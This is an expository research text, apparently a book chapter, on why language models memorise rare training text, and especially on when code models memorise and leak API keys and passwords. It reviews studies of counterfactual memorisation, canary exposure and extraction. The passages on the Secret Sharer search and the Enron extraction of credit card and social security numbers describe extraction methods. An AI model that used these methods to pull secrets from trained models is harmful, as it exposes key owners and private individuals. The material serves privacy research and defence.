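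The models predicted 16 to 17 percentage points more tokens correctly in their training documents than in new ones. The average memorisation score equals this gap, so it must have been roughly 0.16. Most documents scored near the average. In the news collection, 85 per cent never rose above 0.2 during training. Tables, recipes, text in capitals and documents that mixed languages had the highest scores, some above 0.6. Reports of particular events came next, and pages built from a common template scored close to zero.

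The hardest documents also had low memorisation scores. Many were badly formatted or in a foreign language, and even models trained on them predicted them poorly. These documents were hard to fit, in the sense used for secrets. Memorisation was highest for documents of intermediate difficulty.

Most new documents were barely influenced by any single training document. A few depended strongly on one or two, which resembles the pattern in images, but the strongest pairs were nearly identical texts. One training article raised accuracy on a new document by 0.378, and the two had the same text and the same web address, except that one address used "http" and the other "https". The influence between two differently worded reports of the same turkey meat recall was only 0.036, although the training report's own score was 0.21.

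Influence also fell among the most memorised documents, those with scores above 0.4. Many of these may have been poor text with nothing useful in it. Others may have contained useful information that wasn't relevant to any document in the much smaller validation set. The experiment did not include retraining without the memorised documents, so it can't show how much they contributed to overall accuracy. It confirms that language models memorise individual rare documents, but its evidence that this helps with new text is much weaker than the evidence from images.

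### Translated sentences

Translation falls between classification and language modelling, because the model produces a whole sentence but the source sentence limits which outputs are correct. In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) studied translation from English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian, with a million sentence pairs for each language. They trained 40 models, each for 100 passes over a random half of the data. Scores from two separate sets of 20 models correlated at 0.94, so 40 models were enough for reliable estimates.

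The score is again p_in minus p_out, but each p is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives the tokens of the translation. For a sentence of ℓ tokens, this is the ℓ-th root of their product, so a long sentence does not get a low p merely because of its length. Pairs containing rare words tended to have higher scores. A small network given only surface features, such as word frequency and length, predicted the scores with a correlation of about 0.7.

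The noisiest pairs did not have high scores. One matched "She's not a child anymore" with a German sentence meaning "You spoiled the child, Matthew". The models found such pairs hard to learn even after 100 passes. They more readily memorised small departures from the source, such as a Dutch translation that turned "Is this a hunting game?" into "Is this a game?"

This partly departs from Feldman's account, in which the best learner memorises useless outliers because it can't tell them from useful rare examples. A badly mismatched translation often shares almost nothing with its source, which could help a learner recognise it as useless, a possibility Feldman's model rules out. The models may also just need more training to fit a long, unpredictable sentence than a single class label. Either way, real systems fit some outliers and not others, and Dankers and colleagues suggest that this helps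 explain why noisy web data has worked so well for translation.

The researchers measured the benefit of memorisation by removing groups of English–Dutch pairs with similar values of p_in and p_out, retraining three models without each group, and testing them on professionally translated sentences. Pairs with high memorisation scores generally contributed most to translation quality and to the probability of the correct translation. Pairs with scores near zero contributed least, which agrees with the results for image and text classification.

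The benefit may have a different cause, though. In preliminary checks, high-scoring pairs contained more phrases that appeared nowhere else, and removing these pairs mainly hurt predictions of improbable tokens. A pair could therefore help by teaching the model rare words and phrases, even if no test sentence resembled it as a whole.

The researchers also inserted a single token into a source sentence and checked whether the translation then lost nearly all resemblance to the correct one. The training sentences on which models failed in this way tended to have higher memorisation scores.

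### Where text strains the account

A photograph in these experiments has one label, but a model makes about 1,000 predictions for a document of 1,000 tokens. If 12 of those tokens form a quotation found nowhere else, and the model learns the quotation perfectly but gains nothing on the rest of the document, the document's score is only 0.012. The score for a whole document can therefore be low even when the model has completely memorised a short passage. Treating each token as a separate label would suit Feldman's argument better, but none of these experiments measured the benefit of memorisation for individual tokens.

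Copying a text lowers its memorisation score, as with the key in fifty files, but increases the amount of training text that models reproduce. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score among the roughly 38,000 news articles that had at least one near-duplicate. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on data with duplicates generated about ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data.

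Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both effects in one experiment. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. The set contained 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, which differed by a single token in the answer. Training on a unique record lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. But when given the questions, the models generated answers closer to the true ones for records with near-duplicates (a similarity of 0.36, against 0.07 for unique records, where 1 is an exact match).

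Meeus and colleagues propose looking at the influence of every training example on a record, as well as the record's influence on itself. For unique text records, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest, while for those with near-duplicates it was only 1.3 times. They found the same problem in CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, where an image's near-duplicate influenced it as much as the image influenced itself.

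The experiments on documents and translations also went through their data 60 and 100 times, whereas developers of large language models usually train on most documents only once or a few times. The theorem assumes that a learner can fit any example, and one pass may not be enough for that. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) studies this in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released the training data and many intermediate versions. It estimates how much the models memorised each batch and how long the memorisation lasted. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models.

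More recent work on Pythia shows how a rare text can survive the rest of training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared memorised sequences that occurred up to five times in the training data with those that occurred more often. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. In a one-billion-parameter model, the losses on both groups fell below those of comparable unmemorised sequences within the first 1 per cent of training.

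Eichin and colleagues then estimated how updates from other training data would change the loss on each sequence. For the frequent sequences, other data tended to undo the memorisation, so the model needed repetition to keep them. For the rare ones, its average effect was close to zero. A model can thus keep some rare sequences without seeing them repeatedly. The study covered only 32 sequences of each kind, chosen from ones already known to be memorised, so its results don't show how often models keep rare text. It also left out code, because many of the memorised samples were boilerplate.

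The most basic difficulty is that a memorised passage may not help a model predict any future text. Learning that one unusual photograph shows a bird can help a network label similar photographs, but learning the exact next word of an old news report helps only when the same word follows a similar context. The coupling that Feldman's argument needs may therefore be close to zero for much of the detail in a document, in which case memorising that detail would add little or nothing to accuracy.

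### Groups inside the model

Defenders of the theory can reply that shared wording is the wrong test, because Feldman's subpopulations depend on how the learner represents the data. Two documents with few words in common might belong to the same group if a model represents them in similar ways. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* suggests that larger models might show strong influence between texts with the same meaning but different wording, and proposes testing this on old and new versions of Wikipedia articles.

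The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the only evidence that two texts belong to the same group is that training on one helps the model with the other, then any benefit can count as support for the theory, and any memorised text that helps with nothing can be called an outlier. In the translation results, for example, sentence pairs that help the model translate a test sentence they don't resemble might share a hidden group with it, or they might just teach the model rare words.

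Researchers also cannot identify the groups just by examining a finished model. Feldman and Zhang took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster than training whole networks, but it found only 38 images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. The original training had already moved the representations of memorised images close to those of other images in their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise. An unusual image's representation may therefore be close to others only because the network trained on that image. A fairer test would choose the groups in advance, using the representation from a model that was not trained on the example, and then measure whether training on one member of a group improves predictions on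 the rest.

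## What the theory does and does not predict about secrets

It is hard to know in advance which examples of ordinary text belong to the same group, but this is easier with secrets. A private key is the right continuation only where somebody has used that same key, so it is usually clear whether memorising it could help a model with new code. For most private keys it could not. Feldman's theorem therefore gives a learner little reason to memorise them, even though they are rare and unpredictable, like the examples the theorem is about.

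### A secret as a label

We can apply the theorem by treating the surrounding code as the input and the secret as its label. In a line that begins "api_key =", the code up to the opening quotation mark corresponds to the photograph, and the key to the word "bird". Strictly, each token of the key is a separate label, because a language model predicts one token at a time. Treating the whole key as one label is simpler and suits the question of leakage, because an attacker needs every token.

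The benefit of memorising the string is then the chance that the same string is the right continuation in new code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes a million new lines that set a password or key. If 20,000 of them use "admin", memorising that default can make 20,000 completions correct. A sample key from a popular tutorial might be right 50 times. A private key will never be right unless someone has copied the project it came from.

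We could treat all the lines that set an API key as one of Feldman's subpopulations, because they look alike. But his model requires the members of a subpopulation to share a label, and these lines contain different keys, so a key learned from one is almost certainly wrong for the next. We could instead give each key its own subpopulation, made up of all the places that use it. Its members would share a label, but a private key's subpopulation has a frequency close to zero in new code. Memorising the key brings almost no benefit in either case.

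Coupling, the tendency of a model to treat similar inputs alike, can even do slight harm here. Suppose a model has memorised one key so firmly that it gives half its probability to that key's first token in any similar code. On a line with a different key, the correct first token then gets only half the probability it would otherwise get, which adds about 0.7 to the loss. The harm ends there, because the first token already distinguishes the new key from the memorised one. Accuracy does not fall at all, since no model could have predicted the new key anyway.

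### Randomness that a learner can recognise

In Feldman's argument, a learner has to memorise useless examples because nothing about them, including their labels, shows how rarely they will recur. With secrets, the label and its surroundings reveal a lot about how rarely the string will recur. A learner that has seen thousands of strings after "api_key =" can discover that hardly any of them appear in a second project. It can then infer that a key it has seen only once is also unlikely to recur in another project.

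A variable name or a prefix such as "ghp_" shows that a key belongs to a class in which almost nothing recurs. That is enough to make it safe to skip memorising the key, even though the name or prefix doesn't show how often that particular key occurs.

Some random-looking strings are useful to memorise, though. The files that list a project's software libraries often contain a long checksum for each library. A checksum looks as random as a key, but it appears in every project that uses the same version of the library. A learner that ignored all random-looking strings would get checksums wrong, so it must also use context. Context isn't always enough, because a test key copied from a tutorial can have the same format as a private key and follow the same variable name.

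Suppose that 2 in every 100 keys that appear once come from tutorials and will recur (these numbers are invented too). If the learner can't distinguish those two from the rest, it has to memorise all 100 to get the benefit. Feldman's argument still applies, but the benefit is much smaller. In his model, memorising the other 98 carries no penalty, so the best learner memorises them all, though one with limited storage might not. The theory therefore permits memorisation of keys but implies that a learner would lose very little without it.

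The argument is stronger for some other sensitive strings. An email address that appears once may belong to a prolific developer whose name will appear in hundreds of new files, or to someone who never publishes code again, and the address gives little sign of which. The same is often true of usernames and user-chosen passwords. A learner that memorised none of these strings would fail to predict the ones that recur.

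| String | Chance that new code needs the same string | Can a learner tell after one appearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Default password | High | Seldom has to, because it appears many times |
| Sample key from a tutorial | Moderate | Sometimes, if it contains a word such as "example" |
| Email address or username | Varies widely | Rarely |
| Password that a person chose | Usually low | Not reliably |
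| Private key issued at random | Near zero | Usually, from its format and the code before it |

The theory gives a better reason to expect a code model to memorise personal identifiers than random keys, although a leaked key often does more immediate damage.

The theory describes an ideal learner that memorises only what helps it with new data. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training data, whether or not a string will ever recur. The thirty random characters of a GitHub token have 178 bits of entropy, so a model that has not seen the token will have an average total loss of about 123 nats on them. Training can reduce that loss only by storing some of the token in the model. A model may therefore memorise a key because doing so lowers its training loss, in which case the leak is a by-product of the training method and not something accuracy requires.

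Experiments with artificial languages give some support to this explanation. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models on strings generated by formal grammars. The models began memorising different strings at different points in training, and by the time a model reached its best average performance on new strings, it had already memorised some of its training strings. Stopping training at that point will therefore leave some strings memorised, whether or not they are useful.

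Ghosh and colleagues also temporarily left strings out of training once the model had learned them. This reduced memorisation and often improved performance on new strings, so at least some of the memorisation was unnecessary. However, their strings followed grammatical rules, while a random key has no rules to learn beyond its format.

### Tasks that force a learner to store irrelevant details

A key might also be an irrelevant detail in an otherwise useful file. A learner that had to store the whole file to benefit from the useful parts would store the key too. Gavin Brown, Mark Bun, Feldman, Adam Smith and Kunal Talwar prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that something like this happens in certain tasks.

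One of their tasks is a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each of N subpopulations has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example contains a subpopulation's number and a prefix of random length from its reference string, and the label is the next bit. Noise flips each bit, including the label, with probability δ/2. At test time, the learner receives a new prefix from one of the subpopulations and must predict the next bit.

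If all the subpopulations are equally common and there are as many training examples as subpopulations, about 37 per cent of the examples are singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation. A singleton gives the learner one noisy copy of part of that subpopulation's reference string. The learner may need any of those bits later and can't distinguish the flipped bits from the correct ones, so it has to keep them all.

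The theorem measures how much of this noise ends up in the model. Let X be the training data, M the trained model and P a full description of the subpopulations, including their reference strings. I(X; M | P) is the number of bits that the model reveals about the training data to someone who already knows P. These bits are irrelevant to the task, because anyone who knows P could predict as well as possible without them. If a learner's error is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

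I(X; M | P) ≥ s × (d + 1)/2 × [h(δ/2) − h(2ε / (τ₁s(1 − δ)²))] − n log₂ N

where n is the number of training examples and s is the expected number of singletons. The function h(p) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability p, and τ₁ is again the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen once. For long strings and a very small ε, the bound covers nearly all the information in the singletons that P leaves open.

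With 1,000 examples, 1,000 subpopulations, strings of 1,000 bits and a 10 per cent chance that noise flips a bit, the noise in the singletons amounts to about 86,000 bits. A learner whose error is within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum must retain at least 63,000 bits of irrelevant information. For a learner 1 percentage point from the optimum, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing, but it would be positive with strings of 10,000 bits.

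The proof models learning as a game between Alice and Bob. Alice receives one example from each of several subpopulations and sends Bob a message, which represents the trained model. Bob then receives a new prefix from one of those subpopulations and must predict the next bit. Alice doesn't know which subpopulation or position he will be asked about.

In about half of the cases, Alice's example is long enough to include the position Bob needs. If noise has not affected the relevant bits, Bob's answer is correct exactly when it matches the bit in Alice's example. Bob could be asked about any position, so a message that usually lets him succeed must contain most of her bits. If he fails in 5 per cent of these cases, for instance, Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty to an average of h(0.05), or about 0.29 bits, per bit of her examples, so the message must contain at least 71 per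 cent of the information in them.

An accurate learner has to do well on its singletons, so Alice could use it to produce her messages. The last step of the proof subtracts everything that the singletons could reveal about the reference strings, which leaves information about the noise.

This theorem concerns the information in a model, which an attacker may not be able to extract. Brown and colleagues therefore also attacked simple classifiers, including neural networks, trained on synthetic data from another of their tasks. The attacker could only query the trained classifier, but on average recovered more than 97 per cent of the bits in the singletons. An attacker can therefore sometimes extract such information, but the experiment doesn't establish that the same is true of keys in a large language model.

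### Whether those tasks resemble code with secrets

Brown and colleagues say their result depends on the examples containing both useful and irrelevant information, and on the learner being unable to tell which is which. They also assume that the subpopulations are independent, but believe weaker versions of the result would hold without this assumption.

In a configuration file for a rarely used framework, the layout helps a model predict other files for the same framework, but the private key does not. The model can usually distinguish the two, because the key sits between quotation marks after a revealing variable name, so it could learn the layout without memorising the key. In the theorem's task, by contrast, useful information and noise are mixed within the same string, and nothing marks the bits that noise has flipped.

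Other details in the file, such as a server name, a port number or a folder path, might be conventions of the framework or particular to one company. A learner can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so the theory gives a reason for it to store all such details. As with email addresses, the argument applies better to an inconspicuous detail than to a random key.

We could instead treat the key as the reference string, making its characters the useful information. The theorem then requires future examples to use the same key. In the numerical example, each subpopulation supplies one in 1,000 future examples. If that share were 100 times smaller and the number of singletons stayed the same, the bound for a learner within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum would fall below zero. A private key that never appears in new code is an even more extreme case.

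Later work by Feldman and colleagues on excess memorisation covers subpopulations with several examples as well as singletons. Suppose there are k equally common clusters. With about k training examples, many clusters have only one example, and the theorem of Brown and colleagues applies. With about k log k examples, singletons almost disappear and that theorem gives no useful bound. Feldman and colleagues show that for some tasks a learner must still retain an amount of information close to the size of the dataset, up to logarithmic factors.

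This is because each feature of a training example is only weakly related to the same feature of a new one, so the learner has to combine a great many of them. Random keys have no such relation. Knowing every character of one GitHub token does not help predict the random part of another, so this result gives no reason to store keys either.

Brown and colleagues give social security numbers as an example of seemingly irrelevant information that models appear to memorise. Their theorem shows that memorising irrelevant data can be unavoidable, but social security numbers are not a clear case of this, because they have a recognisable format and a learner could often tell that one person's number won't help with other people's documents.

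### What the score means for a random key

A model that has never seen a random key has practically zero chance of producing it, so p_out is practically zero and the memorisation score, p_in − p_out, is practically equal to p_in. Random keys are therefore unusually convenient to study, because researchers can estimate the score from one model without training a second for comparison.

The score does not reflect how hard a key would be to guess. A random guess has about 1 chance in 10²⁵ of matching an AWS access key ID, and about 1 in 10⁵⁴ of matching the random part of a GitHub token. Both values of p_out are so small that the difference between them has no visible effect on the score.

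Feldman's theorem also does not predict which of two singleton keys is more likely to leak. Even if its conditions held for keys, τ₁ would be the same for every key that appeared once, and the best learner would fit them all. If a model trained on two such keys reproduces only one, the reason must be how well it fitted each key. That could depend on how long training lasted, how recently the model saw the key, how distinctive the preceding code was or how many tokens the key occupied. The theorem leaves out these factors because it assumes that a learner can fit any label.

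A key that is hard to fit has a low memorisation score for the same reason that badly formatted documents do in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, and the model has not stored enough of the key to leak it.

### Copies raise leakage and lower the score

The relation between score and leakage is different for a key that appears in several files. Let p(c) be the probability that a model outputs a random key when c training files contain it. Removing one file leaves c − 1 copies, so the score for that file is p(c) − p(c − 1). Removing every copy instead gives a score of about p(c), because p(0) is close to zero. The numbers in this table are invented:

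| Files with the key | p(c) | p(c − 1) | Score when one file is removed | Score when all are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.001 | 0.97 |

When a key appears in 50 files instead of 5, the chance of a leak more than doubles, while the score for one file falls by a factor of 120. Ranking keys by that score to find the dangerous ones would put the key in 50 files last, although it is the most likely to leak.

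Other numbers would give a similar result. The scores for copies 1 to c add up to p(c), which can't be more than one, so the average score for a key with 50 copies is at most 0.02. Once the model outputs the key nearly every time, another copy can raise p only slightly.

Training the comparison models on random halves of the data doesn't avoid the problem, because the halves that exclude one particular file still contain, on average, about half of the other 49 copies.

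The part of Feldman's theorem about fitting agrees with the leakage here, but not with the score. In the earlier example of 500 atypical items and 50,000 outliers, an item that has appeared once has a 27 per cent chance of being atypical, and one that has appeared twice has a 97 per cent chance. The case for fitting a repeated item is therefore much stronger, and fitting a random key makes it more likely to leak. Measurements also show that repetition increases extraction, as *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* reports for text in general.

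Repetition in code, however, can be poor evidence that a string will be useful. The theorem treats the training examples as independent draws, but fifty files with the same key may all come from copies of one project. The key then looks common even though no unrelated programmer will need it.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar conflict between measures, but for a different reason. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorised the most frequent string after 6 passes through the data, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. The order was reversed when they measured memorisation by comparing the model with one trained without the string.

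The researchers had removed every copy of the string from the comparison model's data, so leftover copies can't explain this result. The frequent strings were easier to predict unseen because they shared more of the grammar's rules with other strings. A random key shares only its format with other keys, so if researchers remove every copy of it, p_out stays near zero however common the key was, and the score rises with leakage.

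### Predictions to test

These arguments lead to five predictions about experiments on secrets:

1. Among secrets that a model fits equally well, the ones that are harder to derive will have higher memorisation scores. This pattern may disappear or reverse if the model fits the harder ones less well.

2. Among random keys that appear equally often, how hard a key is to guess will not in itself predict whether it leaks. The differences will come from how easily the model fits each key, including how the key is divided into tokens.

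3. As a random key appears in more files, models will reproduce it more often. The score for removing one file will eventually fall towards zero, while the score for removing every copy will keep rising with leakage.

4. Default passwords will be among the easiest strings to extract, but removing any one file that contains them will make almost no difference.

5. Removing private keys from the training data will barely affect accuracy on new code, while removing an equal number of rare but reusable strings will reduce it more. If models nevertheless memorise random keys planted in their training data, the cause is more likely to be the way training fits the data than any need to predict new code.

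## Planted secrets and how often a string must be repeated

To measure how well a model has memorised a secret, researchers need to know how many times it appeared in the training data. The surest way is to insert an artificial secret, called a canary, themselves. Canaries are usually as random as keys, so memorising one doesn't make a model more accurate on new text.

### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, worked out a standard method. They take a sentence with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fill the blanks at random. They add the sentence to the training data a chosen number of times, train the model as usual, and rank every possible way of filling the blanks by the probability that the model gives it. The canary's exposure is then

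exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of ways to fill the blanks and the most probable one has rank 1.

Suppose the canary is a four-digit PIN, one of 10,000 possibilities. If the model ranks it first, its exposure is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3. At rank 100, its exposure is 6.6. A PIN the model never saw would rank about 5,000th on average, which gives an exposure of 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying candidates in the model's ranked order.

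In one test, the researchers planted the number 281265017 in five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on it. The model ranked the number first among a billion candidates, giving it an exposure of about 30. The second-ranked number differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

Even so, a user would probably not have stumbled on the number. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have gone wrong at once. An attacker can do better by exploring the most probable beginnings first and extending them digit by digit. A search of this kind found a nine-digit canary with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. In tests with about 2³⁰ possible canaries, it always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (Estimates can exceed the true maximum of 30 because they come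 from a curve fitted to a sample of the candidates.)

The search also worked on real secrets. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers, and extracted three of the ten numbers. One was a social security number with an exposure of 32, just above the 30 bits that nine digits contain. The other two were credit card numbers with exposures of 48 and 52, just below the 53 or so bits that sixteen digits contain. They could not extract a card number with an exposure of 36.

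### Memorisation begins before overfitting

The model memorised the canary while it was still getting better at predicting ordinary text, so overfitting, in the sense of training for so long that predictions on new text get worse, can't be the cause. With a tenth of the news data, a canary's exposure was already 3 after one pass and 8 after three. In another run, on a twentieth of the data, exposure peaked after ten passes, when the loss on new text was lowest, and further training didn't increase it. Ghosh and colleagues later saw memorisation precede overfitting with artificial grammars too.

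Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay (which penalises large parameters) and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), made no difference. Differentially private training did cut the estimated exposure, from 31 to about 3 or less, even with ε set to a billion, where the formal guarantee is worthless. The best private model had a loss of 1.26 on new text, compared with 1.17 without privacy. The canary was useless for predicting anything else, so losing it can't explain the higher loss, which must come from the effect of the cap and the noise on the rest of the training.

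### Copies, model size and context

The number of copies needed for memorisation varied widely between systems. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, one copy made a canary about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four were enough for the model to memorise it completely. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on more than a billion word sequences. In that model, 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10, and a canary that made up one in a billion sequences was not measurably memorised.

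*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* studies passages that were already in the training data rather than planted there. It tests GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on about 500,000 passages, chosen to include many that occurred hundreds of times. Here a passage counts as extractable if the model reproduces its last 50 tokens exactly.

The extractable share rose by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. It also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, and was very small for passages with only a few. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65 per cent when prompted with 450. An attacker who has the rest of a file therefore has a much better chance of extracting a secret than one who knows only that some line begins "api_key =".

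Few of these passages were easy to guess. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, completed 6 per cent of them, while the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40 per cent. The GPT-2 figure is a rough substitute for p_out.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found a much steeper effect of repetition. Models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. This is compatible with the logarithmic trend because they counted how often a sequence turned up in a model's output without prompting the model with the text that preceded it. A sequence can become 1,000 times as common in that output and still be very rare.

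Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorisation, but only up to a point. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained on deduplicated data emitted about a twentieth as much of its training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, deduplication cut the extractable share from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent among passages with fewer than 35 copies, but made no difference for those with more than about 100. This is probably because no practical definition of a duplicate catches every copy, and a key in two otherwise different files is easily missed.

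Many code models, including StarCoder, also learn to fill gaps. Training software moves a span from the middle of a file to the end, so the code on both sides comes before the span the model has to predict. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared this method with ordinary left-to-right training in two models of 3 billion parameters, using book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times among 103 billion tokens. Extraction from the gap-filling model rose roughly linearly with the number of copies. It was lower than extraction from the left-to-right model when there were few copies, but higher for shorter spans at the highest counts. The gap falls in a different place each time, which may explain the lower extraction at small counts. Replacing the text before the gap with an unrelated passage almost eliminated recall, while replacing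 the text after it reduced recall less.

### Corpus size and position in training

In ordinary data, repeated passages differ from rare ones in other ways. One group of heavily repeated passages in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* was mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing how many times to insert each text. They trained eight main models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with or without inserted text. The insertions included book passages, test questions and invented biographies, each appearing 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

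For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly every test. The researchers conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appears once is safer in a larger corpus. They planted no passwords, but each biography included an email address and a long random identifier, similar to a key. The models memorised these two attributes differently from most others, and could learn one fact from a biography while missing another.

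The experiment doesn't test whether 16 copies in 100 billion tokens have the same effect as 80 in 500 billion, as they would if only relative frequency mattered. Model size also matters, since the 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. With 16 copies in 100 billion tokens, an attacker who knew the rest of a biography could infer a missing detail from the larger model nearly every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

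When a text appears in training can matter as much as how often it appears. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them evenly. The rare sequences that Eichin and colleagues followed stayed memorised, but the researchers had chosen them because they had been memorised.

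Later is not always riskier, however. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned a model with 20 billion parameters on about 10,000 banking queries, some of which had a random four-digit code in the answer. Each code appeared eight times. The table gives the median exposure, for which the maximum is 13.3:

| Learning rate | All copies in the first fifth | All copies in the last fifth |
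|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| Shrinking during training | 8.8 | 1.3 |

Training on a copy of a string changes the model little if the updates are small at that point, even if the copy is recent. Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so moving sensitive data to the start, as Wei and colleagues recommend, could make the model more likely to memorise it in some fine-tuning runs.

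Repetition also increases memorisation less when the model can see the secret elsewhere in its input. If the query already contained the secret code, the model learned to copy it from there. When the researchers then hid the code, its median exposure was below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. Without the code in the query, exposure reached its maximum after only 16 appearances. For the same reason, when a program defines a key once and repeats it further down, the later occurrences probably add little to memorisation.

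### The length and alphabet of random strings

In the most detailed study of random strings, *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), Speicher, Khan and colleagues trained models on strings of 16 to 1,024 random letters, each letter a single token, typically for 100 passes. Most of the models first learned which letters the string used, and for a while did no better than guessing among them. They then memorised the letters at individual positions, in no particular order. Larger models within a family tended to memorise faster. When ordinary text surrounded the strings, the models memorised them more slowly but went through the same phases.

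Strings drawn from 26 letters took fewer passes to memorise than strings drawn from two, even though guessing between two letters is right half the time. Memorisation also slowed when the strings still used all 26 letters but "a" was far more common than the rest. The cause therefore seems to be the entropy of each token, not the size of the alphabet.

One possible reason is that when letters are less predictable, the model needs fewer of them to identify its position in the string. In 1,024 random letters from a two-letter alphabet, any given run of five letters occurs about 32 times, so the model needs a longer run. With a 26-letter alphabet, a run of three is usually unique. Speicher and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, but say it doesn't account for all their results.

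They infer that models most easily memorise the keys that are hardest to guess. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because all the long strings were, in practice, equally hard to guess and differed in how hard they were to fit. Even the string made from only two letters has 1,024 bits of entropy, far more than the 178 in a GitHub token. Higher entropy per token made a string quicker to memorise, but a string with more independent random tokens took longer.

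Memorising some strings also made it easier to memorise others. A model with a billion parameters needed 29 passes to learn its first 26-letter string almost perfectly, but only 8 after it had learned 15 others. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw something similar with codes such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, which they planted in a task for a model that reads screenshots. Codes that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.1, or 7.0 when the training data also contained other codes appearing 8 or 16 times.

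Public code contains many keys in the same few formats, and training on them may make it easier for a model to memorise each new key. But the models in Speicher's experiment also forgot earlier strings as they learned later ones, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger in a code corpus. Canary tests have a similar problem, because planting many heavily repeated canaries can make the rarely repeated ones seem more likely to leak than they would be if planted alone.

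### A secret that appears once

The optimal learner in Feldman's model repeats the label of every singleton. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* finds that large language models, by contrast, rarely reproduce verbatim a passage that occurred only once in their training data. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found that 94 per cent of the sequences memorised by a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. Over a Pythia training run of about 146 million examples, that is at least 29 times.

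A single copy can still slightly lower a model's loss on a string. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies into the training data and compared the model's loss on an inserted biography with its loss on one they had left out. Their largest model trained on 500 billion tokens had the lower loss on the inserted biography 54 per cent of the time after one copy, where chance would give 50 per cent. The figure was 65 per cent after four copies, 90 per cent after 16 and 100 per cent after 64.

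How much a partial memory helps an attacker depends on how many possibilities there were to begin with. An exposure of 10 shortens the list of candidates by a factor of about 1,000:

| Secret | Possibilities | Guesses needed at an exposure of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | About 10 |
| Nine-digit number | 1 billion | About 1 million |
| Random part of a GitHub token | About 10⁵⁴ | About 10⁵¹ |

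A random key has some protection because it is hard to derive. It is safe unless the model has stored nearly all of it, whereas a weak memory of a short secret can be enough to reveal it.

The risk is much higher when a secret appears once in a small dataset that the model trains on many times. The nine-digit canary that Carlini and colleagues extracted with 100,000 queries appeared only once in the news data, but the model trained on it again in every pass. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code creates similar conditions. Copies of a key may also have spread after its owner published it once, as happened with the Brazilian lender's AWS key.

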